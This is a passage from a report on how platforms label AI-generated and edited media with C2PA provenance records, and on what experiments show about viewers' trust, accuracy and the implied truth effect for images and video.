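Other platforms' displays are less well documented. In April 2025, Pinterest announced an "AI modified" label that appears when someone opens an image. Google said in September 2024 that the "About this image" panel in its search tools would use C2PA records to show whether AI had created or edited a picture, but users have to open that panel from a menu. X labelled some of the files in the September 2026 audit but has not publicly explained how it chooses which files to label.

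Meta changed its rules again on 2 December 2026. Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, reports that Facebook and Instagram will reduce the reach of creators who don't disclose their use of AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, adds that the rule covers realistic images, video and audio. A creator whose post loses reach can declare the use of AI or ask for a review. In November, Rodrigue said the labelling duty applied to realistic video and audio, so the rule on images appears to be new.

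The December rules exempt stylised content and minimal edits. Meta learned the need for the second exemption in 2024.

### Real photographs "Made with AI"

Meta's labels grew out of a complaint about a video of President Biden, which someone had edited to loop a moment and suggest that he was behaving inappropriately. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, recommended in February 2024 that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. The looped video involved no AI, so a label that reported only the use of AI would not have applied to it.

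In May 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to posts when the uploader declared AI use or when an image contained standard metadata about AI. Photographers soon found the label on their own pictures. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw it on a basketball photograph he had taken on film 40 years earlier, and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had caused it. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which removing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label.

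In the case of the speck, the metadata accurately recorded that Photoshop had used generative AI to change something in the picture. Meta's software then labelled the picture with a phrase that most people would read as "AI made this". Better signatures or hashes would not have prevented the mistake, because it happened after the software had read the file correctly.

In July 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info". The company said its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). In a case study summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta gave the same reason and said the new label was meant to cover content that AI had made or edited.

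But PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) points out that the new name didn't change which pictures got the label. A photographer who had removed a speck still got the same label as someone who had generated the whole picture. "AI info" is harder to call false than "Made with AI", mainly because it gives much less information. In September 2024 Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that had only been edited with AI. This spared photographers some embarrassment, but it also made the label easy to miss on posts where the edit mattered.

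### Naming the edit or only flagging it

C2PA's guidance now gives "Made with AI" as an example of a label to avoid, because viewers can't tell from it whether AI made all or part of the picture. It also discourages labels such as "AI-edited" unless the display can show how AI affected the content.

The remedy for the leaf edit, a thumbnail of the original and a mark around the changed area, would provide that context. Readers could see at once whether an edit had removed a raindrop or a person and judge its importance themselves, so neither the platform nor the photographer would have to do so in advance.

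This works only if the editing program records the area, which is optional, and the platform keeps the information. "Cropped", like "trimmed" for the mayor's speech, also doesn't show what the editor took out.

A bare flag needs less data and fits beside a username. But Collomosse argued that it means less as AI spreads into ordinary tools, some of which retouch photos without the user realising. A platform can limit the problem by exempting small edits, as Meta now does, but someone must then decide what counts as small. Removing a raindrop may take the same tool and change the same number of pixels as removing a weapon from someone's hand.

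The more detailed approach seems worthwhile for news pictures, where people argue about particular edits. For most holiday photos, a flag that distinguishes "generated" from "partly edited" would probably be enough, with the details available in one tap.

### Marking AI, marking cameras, or leaving a blank

Labels on AI media warn viewers about the files most likely to mislead them, and some laws now require them. But labelling depends on identifying those files. C2PA warns of the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI pictures assume that unlabelled ones are real, which makes any AI pictures that were missed more convincing.

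Labelling genuine captures avoids the need to find every fake. YouTube has such a label, and AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) reports that Instagram has a "Captured with a camera" label, which also covers pictures with minor edits. However, the platform can end up endorsing a forgery, as YouTube did with Buchanan's Pixel video. Camera labels also favour people with recent phones, because a witness's genuine footage of an atrocity would get no label if it was filmed on an old one.

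Both kinds of label leave most pictures unmarked. A platform could write "No provenance information" on those to tell viewers that nobody had checked them, but at present the notice would appear on almost everything, and people would either learn to ignore it or start to distrust ordinary photographs. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests that checking tools might report missing records once records become common and viewers begin to doubt files without them.

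Until then, a feed should probably show nothing when there is no record. But someone using a checking tool has asked a question and needs an answer, so the tool could report that it found no record and that many genuine files have none.

### Label or icon, prominent or tucked away

An icon takes up little space, needs no translation, and can stand for any kind of record, but people have to learn what it means. People can understand a text label the first time they see it, but a two-word label leaves out nearly everything in the manifest. C2PA allows platforms to combine an icon for the record with a short phrase about the source of the picture. That would suit the flood photograph, since a stranger would learn more from "Taken with a camera" than from "cr".

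How prominent to make the label is a harder choice, because a large one interrupts viewers and can make a trivial edit look serious, while one in a menu reaches only people who are already suspicious. *Media Integrity and Authentication* expects platforms to vary prominence according to how sensitive they think the content is and how much an edit matters. This is sensible in principle, but it requires platforms to make the judgements about meaning that C2PA tries to avoid.

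Designs that put the important facts one tap away also rely on people tapping. Meta published figures for the "AI info" label covering 1 to 29 October 2024:

| App | Times the label appeared | Times someone acted on it | Appearances per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 15,000 |
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 17,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 300 |

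Meta counts a view whenever the app draws the label on the screen, whether or not anyone notices it. One person may pass hundreds of labels a day and need to open the explanation only once, so the rate of one in 15,000 doesn't measure how many people care. Still, the figures show that on the two largest apps, almost everything viewers learned from the label came from its two visible words. The much higher rate on Threads, Meta's text-based network, suggests that the setting affects how often people open the explanation, although Meta gives no reason for the difference.

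### Labels that people miss or can't hear

Ide and colleagues interviewed 28 adults in the United States over Zoom and watched them look for these labels. Fifteen were sighted, and 13 were blind or had low vision. In sessions of about an hour, participants shared their screens and opened AI-generated images, videos and audio from a set of 12 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The researchers noted which sources of information participants used before anyone prompted them.

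| Where the information was | Sighted participants (of 15) | Blind or low-vision participants (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 4 | 5 |
| Description | 8 | 3 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Comments | 6 | 1 |
| Visible watermark | 8 | 0 |
| Platform's one-line label | 5 | 0 |
| Platform's label inside the expanded description | 1 | 1 |
| Platform's label alternating with the location | 1 | 0 |

People in both groups relied more on what creators and other users had written than on the platforms' own labels. Such text is a poor substitute for labels. One participant found commenters arguing about whether a post was AI-generated, and others suspected that creators chose hashtags to attract views.

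The sample is too small to estimate how often the public misses a label. The interviewers also first asked about AI-generated media, so participants were already thinking about it and probably noticed more than they would have at home. The last row means little because only Instagram's mobile app had the alternating label and most participants used laptops. One person who did see it explained that a user who has glanced at the spot and read "New York" has no reason to look there again.

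Participants had trouble with both the placement and the wording of the labels. One sighted participant said they would never have expanded YouTube's description to find the label. A blind participant who works in digital accessibility called YouTube's text about "altered or synthetic content" legalese that someone with a cognitive disability might not understand. Several people preferred TikTok's single bold line. Some wanted to know whether AI had produced the voice, the face or only the background.

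Blind participants faced further obstacles because they used screen readers, which read a page aloud one element at a time. A label far down the page may take many steps to reach, and one participant found no proper headings to jump between. Screen readers also couldn't read watermarks or text inside a video, so a creator's accurate "AI commercial" caption was useless to blind participants.

Instagram's automatic image descriptions didn't help either. One described an influencer posing in a subway station without mentioning that AI had made the picture. The accessibility specialist objected to adding the disclosure there because these descriptions are meant to cover what a picture shows, don't work on videos, and are often wrong. Facebook had once described the specialist's puppy photo as a child and a cat.

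C2PA's guidance asks for every indicator to have a text alternative and a logical place in the order a screen reader follows. This would help with icons that screen readers do not announce, but not with videos that start playing immediately. Participants said they heard the soundtrack and the screen reader together and could not follow both. Many of the blind participants preferred a spoken notice, and some wanted it before the video began. Sighted participants mostly favoured a short visual label, and one thought audio would only get in the way. A platform would therefore do better to offer the spoken notice as a setting than to play it for everyone.

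## What experiments show about users' understanding and trust

If the flood photograph has a provenance display, a reader might notice the icon, understand what the record covers, trust the picture or the newspaper more, and judge the stranger's caption more accurately. Studies often discuss these outcomes together as trust, but one can improve while another gets worse. A reader who mistakes the icon for a guarantee of truth will trust the picture more, but may also be more likely to believe that the flood happened this morning.

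Accuracy is the hardest outcome to measure because an experiment needs both true and false claims. If every claim is true, a label that makes people believe everything appears to improve accuracy, and so does a label that makes people doubt everything if every claim is false.

### Provenance in a social media feed

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of how C2PA records affect ordinary users' judgements. Sherman and colleagues had earlier studied video indicators, but measured only how easily people could interpret them. C2PA funded the 2023 experiment, and three of the five researchers worked for Adobe or the BBC, which makes the unfavourable results more convincing.

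The 595 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, first went through a mock feed that resembled Twitter and had no provenance information. They then saw a short illustrated guide to the provenance display and went through the feed again, this time with an icon on each post that opened a history of signers, dates and edits.

Both rounds used the same nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Three were news articles. The researchers took most of the other material from Snopes, a fact-checking site, and wrote plausible records based on what Snopes had found about each item. Two posts were deceptive composites of several sources. Two more paired unedited material with false claims; one of these used a real photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano. The remaining five showed what they claimed to show.

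In each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the image to give reliable information, and how far they agreed with a claim about it. The researchers then calculated whether the record had moved people towards the truth:

correction = |a₁ − A| − |a₂ − A|

Here a₁ and a₂ are a person's agreement with the claim before and after seeing the record. A is the right answer, which is 5 for a true claim and 1 for a false one. If someone's agreement with a false claim falls from 4 to 3, the correction is 3 − 2 = 1. The same fall for a true claim gives 1 − 2 = −1.

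About half of the participants saw only intact records. The others also saw some marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file without updating its record, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. Nobody explained these terms to them.

| Type of post | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive composite, lifestyle topic | −0.75 | −0.92 |
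| Deceptive composite, national topic | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| Honest, in a feed with only intact records | No significant change | No significant change |
| Honest, intact record, in a feed with some broken ones | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Honest, incomplete record | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Honest, invalid record | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The records helped with composites. Participants could see that a picture combined several sources, and their belief in the false claim fell by almost one point. On average, they still ended about one point away from the right answer.

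Every participant saw the plain feed first, so some of the changes could have come from seeing the posts twice. But responses to honest posts barely changed in the feeds with only intact records, which suggests that a second look had little effect by itself.

The flood photograph is more like the two unedited posts with false claims. Feng and colleagues don't report results for those posts separately, but their figures for lifestyle topics allow an estimate. Two of the lifestyle posts were unedited and always had intact records. Agreement with their claims rose by 0.21 points on average, while the average correction was zero. The correction equals the rise in agreement for a true claim and the negative of that rise for a false one. The average correction could therefore be zero only if one claim was true, the other was false, and belief in both rose by about the same amount.

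An accurate record seems to have made a false claim more believable. This finding rests on a single post, and the record may have contained nothing that contradicted the claim. The flood photograph's record contains a date that contradicts its caption, but a reader would have to open the record, find the date and compare the two.

### Honest media with broken records

The experiment also allows a stronger comparison, because participants were randomly chosen to see broken records. When an honest news article had an incomplete record rather than an intact one, the change in trust was 0.48 points less favourable, and the change in belief was 0.43 points less favourable. For another honest article, an invalid record made a difference of 1.13 points in trust and 1.16 in belief, both more than a quarter of the rating scale's range.

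The "incomplete" warning had no detectable effect on how people judged a deceptive composite, but it made people judge an honest article less favourably. The warning added little to the composite because the history below it already showed that someone had combined several pictures.

A warning about broken records improves people's judgement on average only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of flagged posts that make false claims, g is how far people move towards the truth on those posts, and l is how far they move away from it on honest ones. For invalid records, Feng and colleagues measured a gain of 0.57 and a loss of 1.24. The warning would therefore help only if p were greater than 1.24 ÷ (0.57 + 1.24), or about 69%. Each figure comes from one or two posts, so this is a rough guide. But most broken records on a real platform would probably belong to honest files that someone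 had cropped or re-saved.

This supports C2PA's suggestion that apps may hide a record that fails its checks. C2PA still recommends a warning when a signed photo has been edited in unsupported software, and the experiment suggests that such a warning could reduce trust in an honest photographer's picture by about half a point. Feng and colleagues also point out that people could deliberately break records to make media seem less credible. Someone who wanted to discredit the flood photograph could break its record with an ordinary editing program, without stealing a key.

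### Confusing the record with the picture

Feng and colleagues found that participants often confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. A record can be intact for a composite, if the editing software logged every step, and broken for a genuine photograph. One participant wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Others asked for traffic-light colours to show which posts to trust, although the colours in the experiment described only the condition of the record.

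Participants also guessed at what the signers' names meant. One thought "Adobe" meant that somebody had manipulated the image. Another was unsure whether "Getty Images" meant a stock photo. A photographer who crops a picture in Adobe software could therefore come under suspicion just because the record names the program.

Yet participants rated their own understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5. Researchers who asked only this question would have concluded that the display was clear.

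Better wording may not solve the problem. The researchers compared 18 versions of the indicator, which used four names, from "Content Credentials" to "Content History", and came with or without text. They found no significant differences in trust, accuracy or self-rated understanding. The illustrated guide may have hidden differences in how noticeable the designs were, since a few participants said they would have missed the icon without the guide.

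### Labels on news articles

A newer and much larger experiment produced more encouraging results. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,114 adults in Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2024. Each participant saw six previews of news articles from their own country, three from an outlet with high public trust and three from one with lower trust (in Britain, BBC News and The Sun).

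The researchers varied how much information appeared under the pictures. After each set of three articles, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they generally trusted information from that outlet.

| What appeared under the picture | Outlet trust | Credibility of its images | Transparency of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Description, source, date and place | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
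| Full details, including checks and edits | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The figures show the difference from articles with no label. Trust rose with each level of detail, and the effect did not vary measurably with age, gender or politics. The outlets with lower public trust started about one point below the others, so the full label's effect was roughly half the size of that gap. However, the level of detail explained only about 2% of the variation in each person's ratings, because people's existing opinions of the outlets mattered far more.

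The logo alone produced no improvement in the United States, and its effect was small even in the pooled results. Readers have little reason to change their minds when they see a symbol they don't recognize.

The experiment measured whether people trusted outlets more, but it couldn't show whether their judgment improved. The researchers deliberately excluded AI-generated images and didn't test whether a label could expose a deceptive picture. They couldn't verify how the pictures had been edited, so they put the same placeholder text in every edit section, and they made up some other details they couldn't find. Participants' trust therefore rose partly in response to information that didn't describe the picture in front of them. A dishonest publisher might gain trust in the same way by inventing details.

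The less trusted outlets gained slightly more than the others, by about 0.05 points per level of detail. Trattner and colleagues think such outlets could build trust this way. That would be good if readers had been underrating accurate pictures, but this label would also raise trust in the outlet as a whole when a genuine photograph with a complete record appears above a misleading article.

### The BBC's mostly neutral result

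Since 2021, the BBC has studied how its audiences respond to provenance. *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect on trust as primarily neutral, with some instances of an increase. Trust in BBC News content rose among people who didn't use the BBC. The BBC's own reports are more cautious than *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, an article in the market research trade publication Research Live that covered a conference talk about the work.

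When images in the tests had no provenance information, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, then stock images, then the newsroom's own editorial images, but when provenance was shown, they trusted all three equally. Because the overall effect on trust was mostly neutral, the public's pictures may have lost some trust while the others gained. A newsroom might still consider that an improvement, since pictures from strangers need the most checking.

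*Does provenance build trust?* reports more favourable results from the live trial on BBC News articles. Of 1,200 respondents, 83% trusted the media more after seeing Content Credentials, and 96% found them useful. Respondents chose to answer the three multiple-choice questions, and there was no comparison group. Readers who had ignored the panel or hadn't understood it were less likely to take part.

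The BBC's smaller studies are better evidence of what people want. In a survey of 200 people, 76% preferred a medium amount of information. In 15 interviews, participants mainly wanted to know whether anyone had edited or verified the picture and whether AI was used to make it. Ideally, they wanted an independent body to verify it. C2PA has no such body, and in the BBC's trial its own journalists did the checking and signed the result.

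### A letter grade for images

Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, tested whether a letter grade would be easier to understand than a C2PA label. Their "Image Trust Score" runs from A to E and imitates Nutri-Score, a nutrition grade on food packaging in Europe. The 202 participants, from the United Kingdom and the United States, chose articles from a mock news service. Each group saw either no labels, C2PA labels, the score in colour, or the score in black and white.

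All three labels increased participants' trust in the article they chose, but none significantly increased trust in its picture, which was the only thing the labels described. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of another.

Many participants misunderstood what the labels covered. Across the three groups with labels, 44% said the label showed how trustworthy the article was. The share who misunderstood may be higher, because the researchers accepted "how trustworthy the image is" as a correct answer, and a C2PA record doesn't establish that either.

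Participants found the letter grade more appealing and easier to understand than the C2PA label. That could make it riskier, because the grade was meant to summarise the quality of the metadata, but a reader who sees an "A" beside a news picture will probably think it rates the picture itself. The stranger could post a signed copy of the flood photograph under a false caption and still get an A. Participants saw only A grades, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat an honestly presented picture with a D.

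Very few people looked for an explanation. In the C2PA group, 4% clicked on the label or the question mark beside it, compared with 2% and 6% in the groups that saw scores. Each group had about 50 people, so these percentages represent one to three people per group.

People probably open the details less often in ordinary use than they did in the experiment. Meta's figures for its "AI info" label, the closest evidence from a live platform, were far lower, although they count label appearances rather than people.

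This weakens the case for putting details behind an icon. Trattner and colleagues suggest showing the logo first and letting interested readers open the rest. If 4% opened the full details and responded as participants did in that experiment, while everyone else responded only to the logo, the average gain in trust would be

0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.13 ≈ 0.14

This is almost the same as the gain from the logo alone. A news site that wants readers to use the date and place should print them under the picture.

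### Why the results seem to conflict

Provenance reduced trust in news posts by 0.28 points on average in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, but increased trust in news outlets by up to 0.50 in the one by Trattner and colleagues. Most of this conflict disappears when only similar items are compared.

| | Setting | Deceptive items? | Broken records? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Social media feed | Yes | For about half the participants | Trust fell for composites and broken records |
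| Trattner and colleagues | News previews | None intended | No | Trust in the outlet rose |
| Forstner and colleagues | News recommendations | None intended | No | Trust in the article rose, but not in the image |
| Bevan and colleagues | BBC News images | None reported | None reported | Mostly no change in trust |

In the mixed feeds used by Feng and colleagues, two of the three news posts had broken records, and these two posts account for most of the fall in trust. Among honest posts with intact records, trust either stayed about the same or rose by 0.19 on a five-point scale. That rise is about 5% of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings, as is the 0.29 gain on a seven-point scale for the middle label in the news experiment.

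The setting may still matter. The news experiment placed the label under an article from a familiar outlet, so readers could combine it with their existing opinion of the outlet, while most posts in the social media feed came from invented accounts. The studies also measured different things, trust in a single image and trust in an outlet.

People seem to treat a label as a good or bad sign about the trustworthiness of whatever it appears beside, which would explain nearly all the results. A complete record raises trust in the picture, the article or the outlet, and a warning lowers it, whether or not the content is honest. They judge content more accurately only when the label happens to match the truth, as it did for the deceptive composites.

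### What labels do to unlabelled media

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this tendency with AI labels, which on most platforms are the only part of a provenance record that viewers see. The 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, judged whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts combined true or false claims with pictures made by AI or by people. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on the AI pictures, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

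The researchers considered three possibilities. Labels might make people think harder about every post, think harder only about labelled posts, or simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false. The results best fit the last possibility:

- When the picture came from AI and the claim was false, labels helped. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the claims with a label and 82.1% of those without one.
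- When the picture came from AI but the claim was true, participants in the groups with labels were less likely to believe it.
- When a person had made the picture and the claim was false, participants in those groups were more likely to believe it.
- When a person had made the picture and the claim was true, labels made no significant difference.

The third result is the implied truth effect that C2PA warns about, and it applies to the stranger's post. The flood photograph is real, so an accurate system would not give it an AI label. If other posts in the feed have labels, the missing label could make the false caption more convincing.

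To measure overall judgement, the researchers used a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into its position on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell true from false scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For example, a person who believed half of the true claims would score 0.47 if they also believed 32% of the false ones, and 0.41 if they believed 34%.

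The loss was small and only just statistically significant. But there was no overall improvement, which lawmakers who require AI labels to fight misinformation presumably expect. Participants also kept relying on the labels when some were wrong.

Explaining how labels work may not stop unlabelled items from gaining credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on warnings in which this happened even after participants had learned how the labelling worked. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a label's effect depended on context. The experiment used Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing.

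Labels that mark genuine photographs could have the opposite effect and make unlabelled ones look suspicious, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Feng and colleagues found that intact records looked slightly better beside broken ones, by 0.08 points for trust and 0.09 for accuracy. However, every post in their second round had some kind of record, so they didn't test posts without one.

In Forstner and colleagues' experiment, each set of four recommended articles contained two with labels and two without, and the labels had no significant effect on which article people chose. This suggests that readers don't avoid unlabelled pictures when choosing what to read, although they may choose mainly by headline and topic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* still lists how people respond to a mixture of media with and without provenance as a subject for future research.

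Viewers may also be losing trust in real footage for reasons unrelated to labels. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 100 people, realistic AI videos disrupted participants' confidence in authentic ones. If viewers already doubt ordinary videos, it will be hard to tell how much a missing label adds to their doubt.

### Dismissing real footage as fake

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit someone gains by calling genuine evidence fake. Researchers have tested whether such denials work, but not whether a missing provenance record makes them more effective.

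In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses called the story misinformation and argued that it was hard to know what was true. Others tried to rally supporters by blaming political opponents.

Both kinds of denial increased support when participants had only read about the scandal. They worked better than silence or an apology. They mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video, though blaming opponents had some effect in one experiment. The denials didn't reduce trust in the media generally.

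Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a clear effect with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
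|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, first politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, second politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

A manipulation rating of 4 meant "undecided", so participants who had read the first politician's apology remained unsure, on average, whether the clip had been manipulated, even though the politician had accepted that it was real.

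In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared a denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology confirms the accusation and may damage a politician more than saying nothing. Only about a sixth of the denial's advantage in the German experiment (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from a stronger belief that the clip was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by apologising.

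Grohmann and colleagues offer another explanation. Participants in the American experiments already knew something about half of the videos, which may have made those videos harder to deny. The German participants were unlikely to know either politician, so they had little besides the clip and the statement to judge by. The German sample was also small and mostly students. AI video has improved greatly since both studies, which probably makes a false denial more plausible now.

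A case from Sudan shows that people can reject a denial and still have doubts. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a recording involving him was AI-generated, but public investigations found it authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most people who commented on the claim didn't believe AI had made the recording, partly because it contained inside jokes and local expressions. Even so, their comments showed less trust and more uncertainty than comments about an actual deepfake in the same study.

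None of these studies gave people a provenance record or told them that one was missing. A direct test would show everyone the same genuine video and denial, and vary only whether viewers saw an intact record, a broken record, a notice that there was no record, or nothing. The results from the social media feed suggest that an "invalid" warning would help the person lying about the video. It is harder to predict whether an intact record would lead viewers to reject the denial, because they would first have to open and understand it.

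## Showing provenance on video

Most of the experiments on trust used still pictures. Feng and colleagues included video in only two of their nine posts. These results may not apply to the photographer's film of the flooded street, because a label on a video describes something that changes as people watch.

### Why video is different

Viewers can study a photograph and its label for as long as they like, but a video keeps playing, so viewers who stop to read the label may miss part of it. A label may also be right about one scene and wrong about the next if an editor has put a generated scene between two real ones. The sound can have a different origin from the pictures, as when someone adds a cloned voice to real footage.

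Space is also limited in a vertical feed on a phone, where the video fills the screen and the username, caption and buttons already cover part of it. In May 2026 YouTube moved its AI label for realistic content out of the expanded description, where viewers had struggled to find it. The label now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture in Shorts, YouTube's vertical feed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) praises TikTok for showing its own label as soon as a video appears. However, TikTok also accepts a hashtag or a line in the description as disclosure, and viewers may have to expand the text to see it.

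Knowing that a video might be synthetic also seems to change how people watch it. For *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching a mix of real and generated clips. Where participants looked depended more on whether they thought a clip was real than on whether it was. The researchers suggest that awareness of AI can lead people to search for anomalies instead of watching as they normally would. A label could prompt viewers to do this even with genuine footage.

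### How people judge video

The main design study of provenance labels for video, *Designing Indicators to Combat Fake Media* (Sherman, Redmiles and Stokes, 2020), is older than C2PA. It began with hour-long interviews with 24 Americans in June 2020. All of them had a way of checking text, such as searching for other reports. Few had one for video, and those few looked for other footage of the event or relied on the source. One man in his sixties said he could only take somebody else's word for it.

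A follow-up survey of 3,552 online workers suggested one reason. About half said they had heard of deepfake videos, but many admitted looking the term up during the survey. Excluding those people, the figure was 33%, though it would probably be much higher today.

Because people already relied on the source, the researchers decided to design labels to confirm it. In design sessions in July, 19 other Americans imagined seeing a video from a fictional newspaper and sketched what should appear if software could, or could not, confirm the video's source. Most drew a tick or an exclamation mark with a short phrase below the video, usually containing the word "verified" or "unverified".

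Participants then criticised designs the researchers had prepared. They found the date, place and subject too much to read while watching and wanted these behind a "Learn more" link. They also wanted to see the source on the label and, behind the link, the reason a check had failed. They disliked anything that covered the video or made them click before it played.

Five experts with backgrounds in journalism or academia reviewed the favourite designs. They preferred "confirmed" to "verified" because they feared people would read too much into "verified". They also suggested putting a coloured border around the video to make the label harder to miss.

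### Which labels people understood

In August 2020, the researchers tested seven label designs, and an old Facebook warning for comparison, on 1,456 online workers in the United States. Respondents could choose more than one meaning for each label. The intended meaning was that the software had, or hadn't, confirmed which news agency produced the video.

| Label | Chose the intended meaning | Chose only that meaning | Thought the outlet was trustworthy (or not) | Thought the information was accurate (or not) |
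|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirmed Source: XYC News", green tick | 49% | 16% | 53% | 33% |
| "Confirmed Source: Video published by XYC News", green tick | 64% | 22% | 48% | 38% |
| The same words, green border | 57% | 24% | 36% | 34% |
| "Verified Source: Video published by XYC News", green tick | 55% | 15% | 48% | 38% |
| "Unconfirmed Source", orange exclamation mark | 64% | 24% | 36% | 39% |
| "Unconfirmed Source", red border | 57% | 23% | 33% | 33% |
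| "Unverified Source", orange exclamation mark | 61% | 22% | 34% | 38% |

Adding the words "Video published by" made the biggest difference, raising correct answers from 49% to 64%. "Confirmed" also did better than "verified" in otherwise identical labels, but this result is less secure because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A border was about as easy to understand as a tick, and fewer people took it as praise for the outlet.

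Sherman and colleagues recommend labels that are concise, specific and passive (they don't interrupt the video). The results suggest that a concise label should be a short sentence. An icon such as C2PA's "cr" pin is concise but doesn't show viewers what anyone has confirmed.

The advice to be passive has weaker support. It comes from what participants said they liked, and the researchers left interrupting warnings out of the survey even though earlier work on web browsers had found such warnings more effective. Interrupting viewers might be worthwhile for a fabricated video of an election official, but not for a routine record of origin, where it would annoy everyone for little benefit.

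Even the best labels often misled people. With the clearest tick, 64% of respondents chose the intended meaning, but only 22% chose it without also choosing another. The negative labels also misled people. More than a third of respondents took "Unconfirmed Source" with an exclamation mark to mean that the information was inaccurate. This is another reason for a feed to show nothing when a video has no record.

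The survey measured only how people interpreted a label when asked directly what it meant. It couldn't measure whether they would notice the label in a feed, believe a false video less, or decide not to share it. Each label also carried a single statement about the whole video, and none described edits or the use of AI.

### Citations along a YouTube timeline

The closest work on labels that change during playback is about citations. For *Viblio*, Hughes, Wang and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 12 YouTube users about how they judged videos. One mistakenly took YouTube's panel linking to US government health advice to mean that the video's information came from there. Another usually ignored such panels because they looked like advertisements.

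The researchers then built Viblio, a browser extension that lets any user attach a source to part of a video. Each citation appears as a circle on a second timeline below the player, coloured green if the source supports the video's claim, red if it refutes the claim, and blue if it adds information. When playback reaches the chosen moment, the source appears below the timeline for ten seconds by default.

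Twelve people tried the Viblio extension for about 15 days, watching two or three assigned videos each scheduled day. They rated each video's credibility from 1 to 5 before watching and again after watching and using the citations. One person didn't finish. All found Viblio easy to use, and most followed the timeline while the video played.

One participant was distracted by scrolling between the video and the citations, and another struggled to follow the video and read at the same time. A few paused the video instead. Nine of the 12 participants opened five or fewer of the cited sources during the whole trial, and the most active opened 35.

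The study had no comparison group, so its ratings don't separate the effect of the citations from that of watching the video. The citations also came from other users and addressed the video's claims, whereas a C2PA record describes the file. For the stranger's post, a citation to a two-year-old news report might be more useful than the record because it would directly contradict the caption.

Viblio shows that people can use information tied to particular moments, at least on a computer with space below the player, which a phone feed lacks. One of the users interviewed beforehand thought that many citations on a video might be a red flag. A timeline that marked every routine edit could give the same impression.

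*Collab* (2026) also relies on users, who annotated suspected deepfakes on an imitation of X for seven days. Like Viblio, it tested people's comments rather than signed records.

### Warnings and AI labels on video

More recent experiments have tested how viewers respond when they learn that a video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a one-minute video in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others first saw a specific warning that this video was one. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

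| Warning before the deepfake (second experiment) | Thought the official was guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| General | 62.5% |
| Specific | 47.1% |
| Control video, no audible confession | 10.4% |

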